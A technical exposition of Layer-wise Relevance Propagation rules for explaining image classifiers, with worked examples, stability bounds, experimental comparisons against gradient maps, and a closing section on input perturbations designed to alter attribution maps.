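Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · cᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖcₖⱼ⁺ − β · cᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖcₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α = 1 + β

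Each of the two fractions sums to one across the inputs, so the weighted total is α − β = 1 and the rule conserves relevance. The rule keeps negative evidence in the map without dividing by a sum in which positive and negative contributions cancel. Setting β = 0 gives the z⁺-rule. Bach and colleagues found that α = 2 and β = 1 produced sharp maps.

Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) point out in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* that conservation fails at any neuron whose contributions all have the same sign. In the example, both contributions to h₁ are positive, so the β term is missing and, with α = 2 and β = 1, h₁ passes on twice the relevance it received. The map is then (−3.33, 18.33), which adds up to 15, three times the score. Gibaru and Nyiri repair the rule by dividing the relevance of such a neuron in proportion to its contributions. This changes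 the map to (−6.67, 11.67), which adds up to the score of 5.

The repaired map still contains scores much larger than the output, because a positive β creates positive and negative relevance that cancel only when summed. Each layer can multiply the total absolute relevance by up to α + β, which is 3 when α = 2 and β = 1, and this growth can compound in a deep network. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, an early image classifier, but that α = 1, β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet.

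### The zᴮ-rule for pixels

Hidden activations in a ReLU network are never negative, but pixel values often are, because developers usually shift and rescale images before feeding them in. Pixels also have a known range. The zᴮ-rule, which applies only to the first layer, uses the lowest and highest possible values of each pixel, lᵢ ≤ 0 and hᵢ ≥ 0. With w⁺ and w⁻ for the positive and negative parts of a weight, it is

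Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) / Σₖ(xₖwₖⱼ − lₖwₖⱼ⁺ − hₖwₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ

The numerator measures how much more the pixel contributes to neuron j than it would at the value that makes its contribution smallest. That value is the lowest possible one if the weight is positive and the highest if the weight is negative, so the numerator is never negative.

If the inputs in the example are pixels ranging from 0 (black) to 4 (white), the zᴮ-rule gives numerators of 3 and 2 for h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) at x = (1, 2). If x₂ were black, the numerators would be 3 and 4, and the black pixel would get the larger share of the neuron's relevance because darkness at that position increases the neuron's activation. LRP-0 would give that pixel no relevance. The zᴮ-rule conserves relevance exactly, but its result depends on the assumed pixel range, and like the z⁺-rule it cannot show that a pixel lowers a neuron's activation.

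### How a parameter can change the sign of a score

For the input (1, 2), the two-layer network has these maps under the different rules:

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 (γ = 0) | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| ε-rule, ε = 0.5 | −0.26 | 4.33 | 4.07 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 1.14 | 3.86 | 5 |
| γ-rule, γ = 10 | 1.61 | 3.39 | 5 |
| z⁺-rule (γ → ∞) | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1, repaired | −6.67 | 11.67 | 5 |

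The first feature counts as evidence against the class under LRP-0 and as evidence for it under the γ-rule with γ = 1. Its score crosses zero at γ = 1/6. Under the ε-rule, the score reaches zero at ε = 1 and is positive above that. In this example, γ and ε, which are often described as settings that clean up a noisy heatmap, also change the sign of a feature's score.

Either sign is defensible for the relevance of x₁. The slope at this input is −1, so a slight increase in x₁ lowers the score, which fits the negative sign from LRP-0. Setting x₁ to zero also lowers the score, from 5 to 4, because h₂ switches off as x₁ falls and no longer reduces the output. Larger values of γ happen to give the positive sign that fits this drop, so removal tests favour the γ-rule over LRP-0 in cases like this.

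### Deep Taylor decomposition

In 2017, Grégoire Montavon and colleagues proposed deep Taylor decomposition as a common justification for several of these formulas. It compares the inputs of each neuron with a nearby reference point where the neuron's relevance is zero. Bach and colleagues had considered the same idea for whole images.

Take a ReLU neuron j without a bias and assume that its relevance is its activation times a positive constant, Rⱼ = C · max(0, Σᵢaᵢwᵢⱼ). To find a reference point where this relevance is zero, start from the actual activations a and move in some direction, subtracting t·vᵢ from each aᵢ until the neuron's sum reaches zero. This happens at t = zⱼ / Σₖvₖwₖⱼ. The function is linear along the way, so a first-order Taylor expansion is exact and gives input i the amount

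C · t · vᵢ · wᵢⱼ = vᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖvₖwₖⱼ · Rⱼ

Each choice of direction v produces a rule:

- Shrinking all activations in proportion (vᵢ = aᵢ) gives LRP-0. Stopping before the sum reaches zero gives the ε-rule, and the part left over is the relevance that ε absorbs.
- Shrinking only the activations with positive weights gives the z⁺-rule.
- Shrinking all of them, but those with positive weights 1 + γ times as fast, gives the γ-rule.
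- Moving each pixel towards its least helpful value gives the zᴮ-rule.

The derivation also gives a reason to prefer some directions. Reference points for the z⁺-rule have no negative activations, and those for the zᴮ-rule stay within the permitted range of pixel values, so the layer could in principle produce them.

However, the argument can justify far more than these rules. For any shares sᵢ that add up to one, the direction vᵢ = sᵢ/wᵢⱼ yields those shares, as long as no weight is zero. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore allows practically any conserving rule, and the choice of rule depends on how the reference point is restricted. The assumption that C is constant is also doubtful, because moving the activations to the reference point changes other neurons in the same layer, and under the z⁺-rule those changes alter C.

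*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) repeats Sundararajan and colleagues' objection that LRP can give different maps to networks that compute the same function, in a discussion of rules that include one derived by deep Taylor decomposition. On ReLU networks, the objection applies to the z⁺-rule but not to LRP-0 with the biases in the denominators. For example, with non-negative inputs, a network with one hidden neuron per term can compute x₁ + x₂ directly or as 2x₁ − x₁ + x₂. At the input (1, 1), LRP-0 gives (1, 1) for both networks. The z⁺-rule gives (1, 1) for the first and (1.33, 0.67) for the second, because it ignores the subtracted term.

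Two papers from 2026 propose other foundations. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that LRP-0, the z⁺-rule and the αβ-rule each solve an optimisation problem, which is to find the conserving flow of relevance closest to a chosen reference. For the z⁺-rule, the reference is the positive contributions. *Playing the network backward* derives gradients and the whole αβ family from a two-player game on the network. Neither framework settles which rule to use. Gibaru and Nyiri state that their theorem does not determine which reference to use or guarantee a faithful map, so the choice still depends on experiments.

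### Different rules at different depths

Different layers can use different rules. In 2019 Montavon and colleagues recommended LRP-0 near the output, the ε-rule in the middle, the γ-rule in the lower layers and the zᴮ-rule at the pixels. They reasoned that the few neurons near the output each serve many classes, so the rule there should follow the network's function closely. In the middle layers, many stacked convolutions introduce small erratic variations, which ε filters out. In the lower layers, a large γ spreads relevance over whole features rather than scattered pixels.

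In the example network, such a composite preserves the effect of h₂, the neuron that lowered the score. LRP-0 in the upper layer gives h₂ a relevance of −1, and the z⁺-rule in the lower layer passes all of it to x₁, giving the map (1, 4). When the z⁺-rule applies throughout, h₂ gets no relevance, so the map is (1.67, 3.33) and does not reflect h₂'s effect.

This matters for telling classes apart, because two classes can draw on the same active neurons with opposite weights. Gibaru and Nyiri compared VGG-16's maps for the most likely and second most likely classes on 50 photographs. Under the z⁺-rule, the pixel rankings in the two maps were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 1.00, compared with 0.76 under LRP-0. The repaired αβ-rule with β = 1 also gave 1.00, so allowing negative relevance in every layer did not solve the problem.

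Researchers adopted composites on the basis of looking at heatmaps, well before anyone had measured their benefit. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) tested the practice on object-detection tasks and found that layer-dependent rules represented the model's reasoning better than a single rule did, placed more of the relevance on the object and distinguished better between classes. Placement on the object is the weakest of these as evidence of faithfulness, because a network may rely on the background, and a map that showed this would score badly.

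Composites have since become a standard option in software. Zennit's EpsilonPlusFlat, for example, applies the ε-rule to fully connected layers, the z⁺-rule to convolutions and a "flat" rule to the first layer. The flat rule divides each neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, which makes the heatmap smoother but discards pixel-level detail.

### Removal tests of the rules

Gibaru and Nyiri compared single rules on 200 photographs with VGG-16. They blurred patches of 16 × 16 pixels and, like Lee and Millan Arias, measured the area between the output curves for the two removal orders. A larger area is better. They tested the repaired version of the αβ-rule.

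| Rule | Faithfulness | Negative share of relevance | Share of score left to biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.053 | 50% | 92% |
| z⁺-rule | 0.431 | 0% | 16% |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.431 | 20% | 32% |
| Random map | −0.001 | – | – |

LRP-0 does only slightly better than a random map. Testing on patches puts it at a particular disadvantage because its scores alternate in sign from pixel to pixel and largely cancel within a patch. The z⁺-rule and the αβ-rule tie, although the αβ-rule placed slightly more of its relevance on the animal in a separate set of pet photographs (86% compared with 82%).

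The gap closes on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer classifier whose hidden activations can be negative. The z⁺-rule lost a median of 45% of the score there, at neurons that had no positive contributions. After the same repair as for the αβ-rule, it conserved the score and reached a faithfulness of 0.216, the same as LRP-0. With α = 2 and β = 1, the overall amount of relevance grew to 21 times the score. The highest faithfulness, 0.249, came from a version that sets each neuron's α to its activation divided by the largest activation in its layer. On VGG-16, this version reached 0.419, slightly worse than the plain z⁺-rule.

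The supplement to the 2026 version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* reports experiments with different values of β and γ. Binder and colleagues removed parts of 1,000 ImageNet images, most relevant first, and tracked the output of three networks: ResNet-50, the more recent convolutional network EfficientNetV2-S, and the image transformer SwinV2-Tiny. Faithfulness on these networks fell when β was too high or γ was too low. Both results favour rules close to the z⁺-rule and are consistent with the γ-rule outperforming the ε-rule in *Playing the network backward*.

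A γ that works on a ReLU network may be too low for a transformer. For SwinV2-Tiny, a transformer, Binder and colleagues present γ = 10 as too low and γ = 1000 as appropriate on a photograph of a tricycle. This is a single image, but the condition γ > (N/P)² suggests why a transformer might need such a large value. Its activations take both signs, so negative contributions can easily outweigh positive ones, and γ = 10 is enough only when N is below about 3.2 times P.

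Binder and colleagues also introduce a "lifted" γ, which they tune automatically so that the result depends less on the value the user picks. To test how much maps vary under random changes of brightness, contrast and colour, they computed two averages of 25 maps each for the same image, scaled both to the same length and measured the distance between them. With an ordinary γ of 1000, this distance was three to five times as large as for gradient maps on all three networks. With a lifted γ of 1000, it was 0.3 to 0.6 times as large. The choice of γ can therefore determine whether LRP is more or less stable than the gradient.

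The figures for the ordinary γ-rule on EfficientNetV2-S changed greatly between versions of the paper. In the 2025 version, averages of 25 maps under Gaussian noise, without scaling, vary about 2,200 times as much for the gradient as for the γ-rule with γ = 1000. In the 2026 supplement, the ratio is 0.9. The γ-rule's results on this network evidently depend heavily on details of the implementation or the test.

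### Choosing the parameters

LRP has several rules, most of them with a parameter, and each layer can use a different rule, so one prediction has a very large number of possible maps. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2023) first restructures the network without changing its function, for example by merging batch normalisation into neighbouring layers, and then searches over combinations of rules and parameters. *EVO-LRP* (2025) uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws candidate parameter values from a normal distribution, scores the resulting maps, shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best candidates, and repeats. The tuned maps scored better than those of traditional attribution methods.

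The outcome depends on the score that the search maximises. EVO-LRP can optimise for faithfulness or for sparseness, which is higher when relevance is concentrated on fewer pixels. A map with a single non-zero pixel is as sparse as possible and can still be wrong. Tuning for faithfulness is safer, but it has the weaknesses of removal tests. A fair comparison with other methods requires tuning those as well and testing all of them on images that the search did not use.

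A setting that is good on average may be unreliable for a particular image. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen varied the settings of several attribution methods on 1,735 ImageNet images. The seven methods they examined did not include LRP, but did include gradient×input, which has no settings to vary. For the others, changing a single setting often changed individual maps dramatically, and for one method, changing only the random seed did too. Average accuracy over the dataset did not reveal this. The maps were more consistent for classifiers trained to resist small changes to their input, so part of the sensitivity comes from the network.

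LRP has no random seed, so the same settings always produce the same map. But researchers who use removal tests choose γ by its average effect over many images, and the value at which a feature changes sign differs from one image to the next. In the two-layer example, that value is 1/6 for the input (1, 2). For the input (1, 1), the first feature scores −1 under LRP-0 and changes sign at γ = 1/3. Anyone who relies on the sign of a score in a single map can check it by recomputing the map with several values of γ.

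## Why relevance maps often vary less than gradients under random changes

Random noise changes every pixel slightly, which switches some ReLU neurons on or off. Each switch abruptly changes the network's slope, and so the gradient map. Under most LRP rules other than LRP-0, a neuron passes back less relevance as its activation falls, so the relevance map changes little when the neuron switches off.

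### What happens when a neuron switches off

The two-layer network from the earlier sections shows the difference. It computes f = 2h₁ − h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂). At x = (0.67, 2), h₂ is only 0.01. Lowering x₁ to 0.66 reduces h₂ to zero, but the output only falls from 5.33 to 5.32.

| Map | At (0.67, 2) | At (0.66, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input (LRP-0) | (−0.67, 6.00) | (1.32, 4.00) |
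| ε-rule, ε = 0.5 | (1.00, 3.12) | (1.02, 3.08) |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | (1.33, 4.00) | (1.32, 4.00) |
| z⁺-rule | (1.34, 3.99) | (1.32, 4.00) |

Under gradient×input, the first feature changes sign and the second loses a third of its score. Dividing the change in the map by the change in the input gives about 282 for gradient×input and 1.9 for the z⁺-rule.

The z⁺-rule is a trivial case here because h₂ lowers the output and therefore never receives any relevance. The γ-rule is a better illustration. With γ = 1, h₂ has a relevance of −0.005, and the two inputs receive −0.010 and 0.005 from it. Under LRP-0, they receive −2.01 and 2.00, and these amounts drop abruptly to zero when h₂ switches off.

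The general pattern follows from writing a neuron's relevance as its activation times a factor from the layers above, Rⱼ = aⱼCⱼ. Let Pⱼ be the sum of the positive contributions to neuron j. While the neuron is active, input i receives from it

- cᵢⱼ · Cⱼ under LRP-0,
- cᵢⱼ⁺ · (zⱼ/Pⱼ) · Cⱼ under the z⁺-rule,
- (cᵢⱼ + γcᵢⱼ⁺) · zⱼ/(zⱼ + γPⱼ) · Cⱼ under the γ-rule.

Under LRP-0, the activation cancels against the denominator, so the neuron passes on the full amount until it switches off. The z⁺-rule keeps the factor zⱼ/Pⱼ. Without a bias, this factor lies between 0 and 1 and falls smoothly to 0 as the neuron approaches its kink, the point where it switches. The slope of a ReLU, by contrast, jumps between 0 and 1 at the kink.

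Any γ above zero also produces a fade, but the size of γ determines how close to the kink the fade begins. The factor zⱼ/(zⱼ + γPⱼ) falls to one half at zⱼ = γPⱼ. For h₂, where Pⱼ is about 2, this happens at an activation of about 2 if γ = 1, but at about 0.02 if γ = 0.01. A rule with a very small γ is therefore continuous in theory but behaves much like gradient×input under changes of realistic size.

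The ε-rule fades in a similar way, with the factor zⱼ/(zⱼ + ε).

In a deep network, the factor Cⱼ also has to stay steady. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Grégoire Montavon and colleagues argue that it roughly does under the z⁺-rule, where

Cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ⁺ · (aₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁺) · Cₖ

A single activation enters this expression only through sums over many neurons, so a small change in that activation has little effect. For the gradient, the corresponding factor is Σₖ wⱼₖ · sₖ · Cₖ, where sₖ is 1 if neuron k is on and 0 if it is off. Each neuron that switches on or off in the layers above adds or removes a whole term.

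### Shattered gradients

Deep networks have so many kinks that derivatives at different inputs can become almost unrelated. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this in untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons per hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted gradually from one input to the next, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, meaning that the derivative at one input gave almost no information about the derivative at the next. A 50-layer residual network fell in between.

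Balduzzi and colleagues also proved how fast the similarity disappears. For a neuron L layers below the output of a plain network, the correlation between its derivatives at two typical inputs is

1/2ᴸ

In the proof, the derivative is a sum over all paths of active neurons to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Because the weights are random, different paths are uncorrelated, so only paths that are active for both inputs make the derivatives at the two inputs correlated. The theorem assumes that each input activates half of the neurons in a layer and that a quarter are active for both. Each extra layer therefore halves the proportion of one input's active paths that the other input shares, and ten layers reduce the correlation to about 0.001.

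Residual connections slow the decay because they let signals bypass each block. With batch normalisation, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L. For a residual network of 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.1. Scaling each block's output to a tenth raises the prediction to 0.7.

The theorem applies to networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. The theorem also concerns typical pairs of inputs, which are further apart than two noisy copies of one photograph. It therefore gives a reason to expect noisy gradient maps but does not measure the noise in a trained classifier. Smilkov and colleagues provide more direct evidence, having seen a pixel's derivatives fluctuate sharply between two nearly identical images.

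The z⁺-rule also sums contributions from paths, but none of its terms is negative if the score is positive. When a change in the input closes some paths and opens others, it replaces some positive terms with others. The sum usually changes less than a sum of terms with random signs, most of which cancel.

### Explanation continuity

Montavon and colleagues made this kind of steadiness a requirement, which they call explanation continuity. If two inputs are nearly equivalent, their explanations should be nearly equivalent too. To measure it, they look for the largest value of

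‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

over pairs of different inputs. The numerator adds up the absolute changes in all scores. The measure resembles the local Lipschitz constant, except that the search covers the whole input domain.

Their example is the maximum of two non-negative numbers, max(x₁, x₂), which a small ReLU network can compute as

ReLU(½·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ½·ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ½·ReLU(x₁ + x₂))

Gradient×input gives the whole score to the larger number. The map is (1, 0) at the input (1, 0.99) and (0, 1) at the input (0.99, 1). Under the z⁺-rule, if x₁ is larger, the map is

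(x₁ − x₂/2, x₂/2)

The map therefore changes only from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505) between the same two inputs.

Because of this smooth transition, z⁺ scores can disagree with the effect of removing an input. At (2, 1), the z⁺-rule gives the second number a score of 0.5, although setting that number to zero would leave the maximum unchanged. Gradient×input gives (2, 0), which agrees with the removal test. The z⁺ map is still defensible, because it matches each number's average contribution to the maximum when the two are added one at a time, in either order. The second number raises the maximum from 0 to 1 if it comes first and adds nothing if it comes last, so its average contribution is 0.5. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.

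Montavon and colleagues moved a handwritten "2" from left to right across the input of a convolutional network trained on MNIST. They divided each attribution map into four quadrants and tracked the total score in each. The network's output varied fairly little during the move. The quadrant totals fluctuated strongly for the squared gradient and gradient×input, but changed reasonably smoothly for LRP with rules from deep Taylor decomposition. The demonstration used only one digit, but it tested a natural change to an image, and the map should shift gradually as the object moves.

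### Where relevance still jumps

When β is positive, the αβ-rule can produce maps that jump more than the gradient. In the two-layer network at (0.67, 2), h₂ makes the only negative contribution to the output. With α = 2 and β = 1, it therefore receives the entire negative share, −5.33, although it lowers the output by only 0.01. The repaired version of the rule gives the map (−7.99, 13.32). When h₂ switches off, the map jumps to (1.32, 4.00), nearly five times as far as the gradient×input map jumps.

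This is an extreme case. In a large network, many neurons usually split the negative share, and one that is about to switch off gets very little of it. A constant in the denominators also helps. *Playing the network backward* adds ε separately to the positive and the negative denominator of the αβ-rule. With ε = 0.5, the relevance of h₂ in the example shrinks from −5.33 to −0.10.

Positive biases can cause jumps even under the z⁺-rule. Suppose a neuron has a bias of 1 and a single positive contribution of 0.01. If the denominator leaves out the bias, that one input receives all of the neuron's relevance, and when its contribution reaches zero, no input is left to receive it. Montavon and colleagues recommend training networks with zero or negative biases, which rules this case out. If a network does have positive biases, they can be included in the denominator. In this example, the bias then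 absorbs 99% of the relevance, and the input's share shrinks gradually to zero as its contribution does.

To avoid the jumps that max pooling causes, Montavon and colleagues recommend dividing the relevance in proportion to the activations. Two activations of 1.00 and 1.01 then receive 49.8% and 50.2% of the relevance, so it hardly matters which is larger. But the smaller activation had no effect on the pooling layer's output, so this rule is somewhat less faithful to the network's computation.

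### A bound that does not depend on the weights

Binder and colleagues looked for a general reason why LRP maps should vary less than gradients. They studied the average of the maps computed for several randomly altered copies of one image. Such averages occur in SmoothGrad and SmoothLRP, and in medical imaging, where practitioners often run a network on several recoloured versions of a scan.

Their analysis collects the fractions for each layer in a matrix. Each column lists the fractions of one upper-layer neuron's relevance that go to the neurons below. Under a conserving rule, every column sums to one. Multiplying the matrices of all layers gives the LRP map, just as multiplying matrices of weights and slopes gives the gradient. The backward pass starts from a relevance of 1 rather than from the score, so the map contains shares of the score.

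For the input (1, 2) in the two-layer network, the lower matrix under the z⁺-rule has the columns (1/3, 2/3) for h₁ and (1, 0) for h₂. The upper matrix has the single column (1, 0), because only h₁ raises the output. Their product is (1/3, 2/3), and multiplying it by the score of 5 gives the earlier map (1.67, 3.33).

If β = 0, no entry is negative. A product of such matrices again has non-negative columns that sum to one, so every pixel's share lies between 0 and 1, no matter how large the network's weights are. The value range, the distance between the highest and lowest possible share, is therefore at most 1. For β above 0 and a network of n layers, Binder and colleagues prove a range of

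2ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 + 2β) · (1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹

With β = 1, this limit is 12 for two layers and about 790,000 for ten. It does not depend on the weights, but it is loose. As β approaches 0, it tends to 2ⁿ⁻¹ rather than 1. A simpler argument gives a tighter limit. Each layer multiplies the total absolute relevance by at most 1 + 2β, so under a conserving rule the range cannot exceed (1 + 2β)ⁿ. With β = 1, that is 9 for two layers and 59,049 for ten.

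The γ-rule needs the condition from the previous section, which requires γ to exceed both 1 and the squared ratio of negative to positive contributions, (N/P)². For γ of at least 4, the range is then at most

2ⁿ⁻¹ · bⁿ⁻¹ · (b + 1/(√γ − 1)), with b = (1 + γ)/(1 + γ − √γ)

For ten layers and γ = 100, this comes to about 1,600. The weights are not in this formula either, but they affect the activations and therefore whether a given γ meets the condition. The "lifted" γ in the 2026 supplement by Binder and colleagues enforces the condition by raising γ to (1 − z/P)² in any neuron where the chosen value is lower. Without a bias, this minimum equals (N/P)².

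For the gradient, the corresponding range is

2 · Lⁿ⁻¹ · ‖Wₙ‖ · … · ‖W₁‖

where L is the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for a ReLU, and ‖W‖ is the size of a layer's weight matrix. Large weights therefore permit large gradients. If one doubles every weight in a ten-layer ReLU network without biases, each derivative becomes 1,024 times as large, while the shares under the z⁺-rule stay the same.

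However, the doubled network has the same gradient heatmap, because every derivative grew by the same factor. The size of the weights changes the scale of a gradient map but does not necessarily change its pattern, so the two bounds do not show that the pattern of an LRP map is more stable than that of a gradient map.

### How many copies an average needs

A limited range matters because of Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of m independent values is likely to stray from its expected value:

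P(|average − expected value| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2t²m / range²)

Solving for m gives the number of copies that keeps the error of one pixel's score below t with probability 1 − δ:

m = range² · ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

For a range of 1, an error of 0.1 and a probability of 95%, this gives 185 copies. For the αβ-rule with β = 1 in a two-layer network, where the range is 12, it gives about 26,600. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m for both gradients and LRP, so the bounds differ only by a constant factor.

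Even the favourable figure of 185 gives little reassurance for images. Under the z⁺-rule, the shares of all 150,528 input values of a 224 × 224 colour image add up to one, so the average share is about 0.0000066. An error of 0.1 is about 15,000 times that, and even a completely blank map would be accurate to within 0.1 for almost every pixel.

If the error must be no larger than the average share, the required number rises to about 42 billion copies. Bernstein's inequality lowers this to about 1.5 million because it also accounts for the fact that values with such a small average cannot vary much. Users of these methods average over tens of copies. If 25 copies are enough in practice, real pixel scores must vary far less than the bound allows, and only an experiment can show whether they do.

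### The experiment on 1,000 photographs

Binder and colleagues tested three trained networks, ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-S and SwinV2-Tiny, on the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. They altered each image in two ways. The first added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which is strong because the usual preprocessing gives pixel values roughly the same spread. The second made random photometric changes, varying brightness by up to 12.5%, contrast by up to 50%, and saturation and hue by smaller amounts.

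Binder and colleagues measured the distance between two averages of maps for the same image, each computed from its own set of 25, 50 or 100 altered copies. They divided the median distance for a gradient method by the median distance for an LRP rule. A ratio above 1 means that the gradient method varied more.

Without normalisation, the ratios in the 2025 version of the paper range from 337 to about 78,000 for β = 0 and from 52 to about 10,700 for β = 1. For the plain gradient, whose derivatives Binder and colleagues squared, the ratio depends on the units of the input. If a programmer stores pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 and adjusts the first layer to match, the derivatives become 255 times smaller and their squares about 65,000 times smaller, while the LRP map does not change. The ratio falls by the same factor as the squares, although both heatmaps look the same as before.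 Gradient×input is not affected, because the smaller derivatives and larger pixel values cancel.

Scaling each average to length 1 before measuring the distance gives a more informative comparison. The table shows these normalised ratios against the plain gradient for averages of 25 copies. The figures come from the 2025 paper and from the supplement to the version that Binder and colleagues presented in June 2026 at CVPR, a computer vision conference.

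| Network and change | β = 0 (2025) | β = 0 (2026) | β = 1 (2025) | β = 1 (2026) | γ = 1000 (2025) | γ = 1000 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-S, Gaussian | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| EfficientNetV2-S, photometric | 2.8 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-50, Gaussian | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-50, photometric | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
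| SwinV2-Tiny, Gaussian | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| SwinV2-Tiny, photometric | 3.5 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The advantage of LRP shrinks from thousands to single digits. Across all numbers of copies, the 2025 ratios are between 2.1 and 5.1 for β = 0 and between 0.9 and 2.2 for β = 1. Only β = 0 beats the gradient in every row of both versions. In the 2026 figures, the gradient does better than LRP with β = 1 under Gaussian noise on all three networks. This partly fits the theory, because a positive β lets both positive and negative relevance grow from layer to layer, but the theory does not predict that LRP with β = 1 would do worse than the gradient.

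The γ-rule on SwinV2-Tiny shows how much the normalisation matters. In the 2025 paper, the gradient averages of 25 noisy copies were 1,235 times as far apart as the LRP averages before normalisation, but only 0.4 times as far apart after it. The likely cause of the low ratio after normalisation is that the condition on γ was not met. Binder and colleagues did not check the condition in this experiment, and the mixed signs of a transformer's activations make it hard to meet. Results in the 2026 supplement support this explanation, since the lifted γ raises the ratio for SwinV2-Tiny under Gaussian noise from 0.2 to 2.1.

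The p-values in the paper are mostly tiny, but with 1,000 paired images they are a poor measure of effect size. On ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, for example, β = 1 has a ratio of only 1.1 with 50 copies, yet the p-value is 6 × 10⁻⁴².

### What the normalised distance measures

If V is the total variance of a single map under the random changes, two averages of m maps are typically √(2V/m) apart. Scaling them to length 1 divides this by the length of the expected map, so the normalised distance is roughly

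√(2V/m) / ‖expected map‖

The test therefore compares the part of a map that varies between copies with the part that all copies share. A method can do well because its maps vary little or because their shared part is large. The distance is zero for a constant map.

Maps without negative scores have an advantage here because their scores cannot cancel in the average. This applies to the z⁺-rule and to the squared derivatives that represent the plain gradient in the 2025 paper. Gradient×input keeps both signs and does much worse under Gaussian noise, where its averages were 5.4 to 8.7 times as far apart as those for β = 0. It also multiplies each derivative by the noisy pixel value, which can change sign under noise this strong. Under photometric changes, its ratios in the 2025 paper were only about 2.3 to 3.1.

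Averaging more copies did not always bring the methods closer together. On EfficientNetV2-S, the ratio for gradient×input under Gaussian noise rose from 6.5 with 25 copies to 8.7 with 100, although in theory both errors shrink at the same rate. One possible reason is that the normalised distance has a ceiling. Two unrelated maps of length 1 with mixed signs are about √2 apart. Adding copies hardly reduces the distance between two averages that are still mostly noise, whereas the distance between two LRP averages is already falling.

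### Single maps under random changes

Maximum-sensitivity tests sample random changes rather than deliberate attacks, and they measure the change in individual maps, not averages. *Playing the network backward* reports these tests on 200 photographs for ViT-B/16, an image transformer. It also reports pixel-flipping over the first 20% of each image on 565 photographs. Lower values are better in both columns. AttnLRP is a version of LRP designed for transformers.

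| Method | Maximum sensitivity | Pixel-flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 1.290 | 8.08 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 0.597 | 7.02 |
| AttnLRP | 0.456 | 6.43 |
| γ-rule, γ = 2 | 0.300 | 6.64 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1, ε = 0.5 | 0.166 | 6.97 |

All three LRP variants are more stable than SmoothGrad, and each needs about a tenth of the computing time or less because it does not average over noisy copies of the input. They are also at least as faithful on this test. Among the three, however, the more stable variants are less faithful. The αβ-rule is the most stable and the least faithful, and its map also changes less than any other method's when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers.

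The low sensitivity of the αβ-rule seems to conflict with the results of Binder and colleagues, in which β = 1 often did no better than the gradient. The networks and measures differ, and the constant ε = 0.5 probably contributes too, because it limits how much relevance a nearly inactive neuron can receive.

Stability also depends on how strongly a rule concentrates relevance. *Playing the network backward* tunes a variant of the αβ-rule to place relevance on the labelled object, partly by sending more of each neuron's relevance to its largest contributions. This variant has a maximum sensitivity of 0.729, more than four times that of the original rule and higher than SmoothGrad's. When most of the relevance follows the largest contribution, a small change that makes a different contribution the largest can redirect it, much as in max pooling.

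## Input changes chosen to alter the map

An attacker with access to the network can compute how each pixel value affects the attribution map. The attacker can then combine thousands of tiny changes that all shift the map in the same direction, instead of relying on random noise. These attacks work on both LRP and gradient maps.

### Attacks without a target map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for the change δ that moves the map e(x) as far as possible:

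maximise D(e(x), e(x + δ)), with |δᵢ| ≤ r for every pixel value and the same predicted class

They tried three definitions of the distance D:

- The top-k attack lowers the total score of the k pixels that ranked highest at the start.
- The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass, the average pixel position weighted by score.
- The region attack raises the total score inside a region that the attacker picks.

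Each attack ran for 300 steps. At every step, it moved each pixel value slightly up or down, whichever increased D, while keeping the value within r of the original. It then returned the image with the largest D among those whose predicted class had not changed.

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs with SqueezeNet, a small image classifier. As a baseline, they randomly added or subtracted 8 from each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. Even with this random noise, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Two unrelated maps would share about 2%. But the overall shape of the maps hardly changed, because the noise mostly reshuffled scores within small areas.

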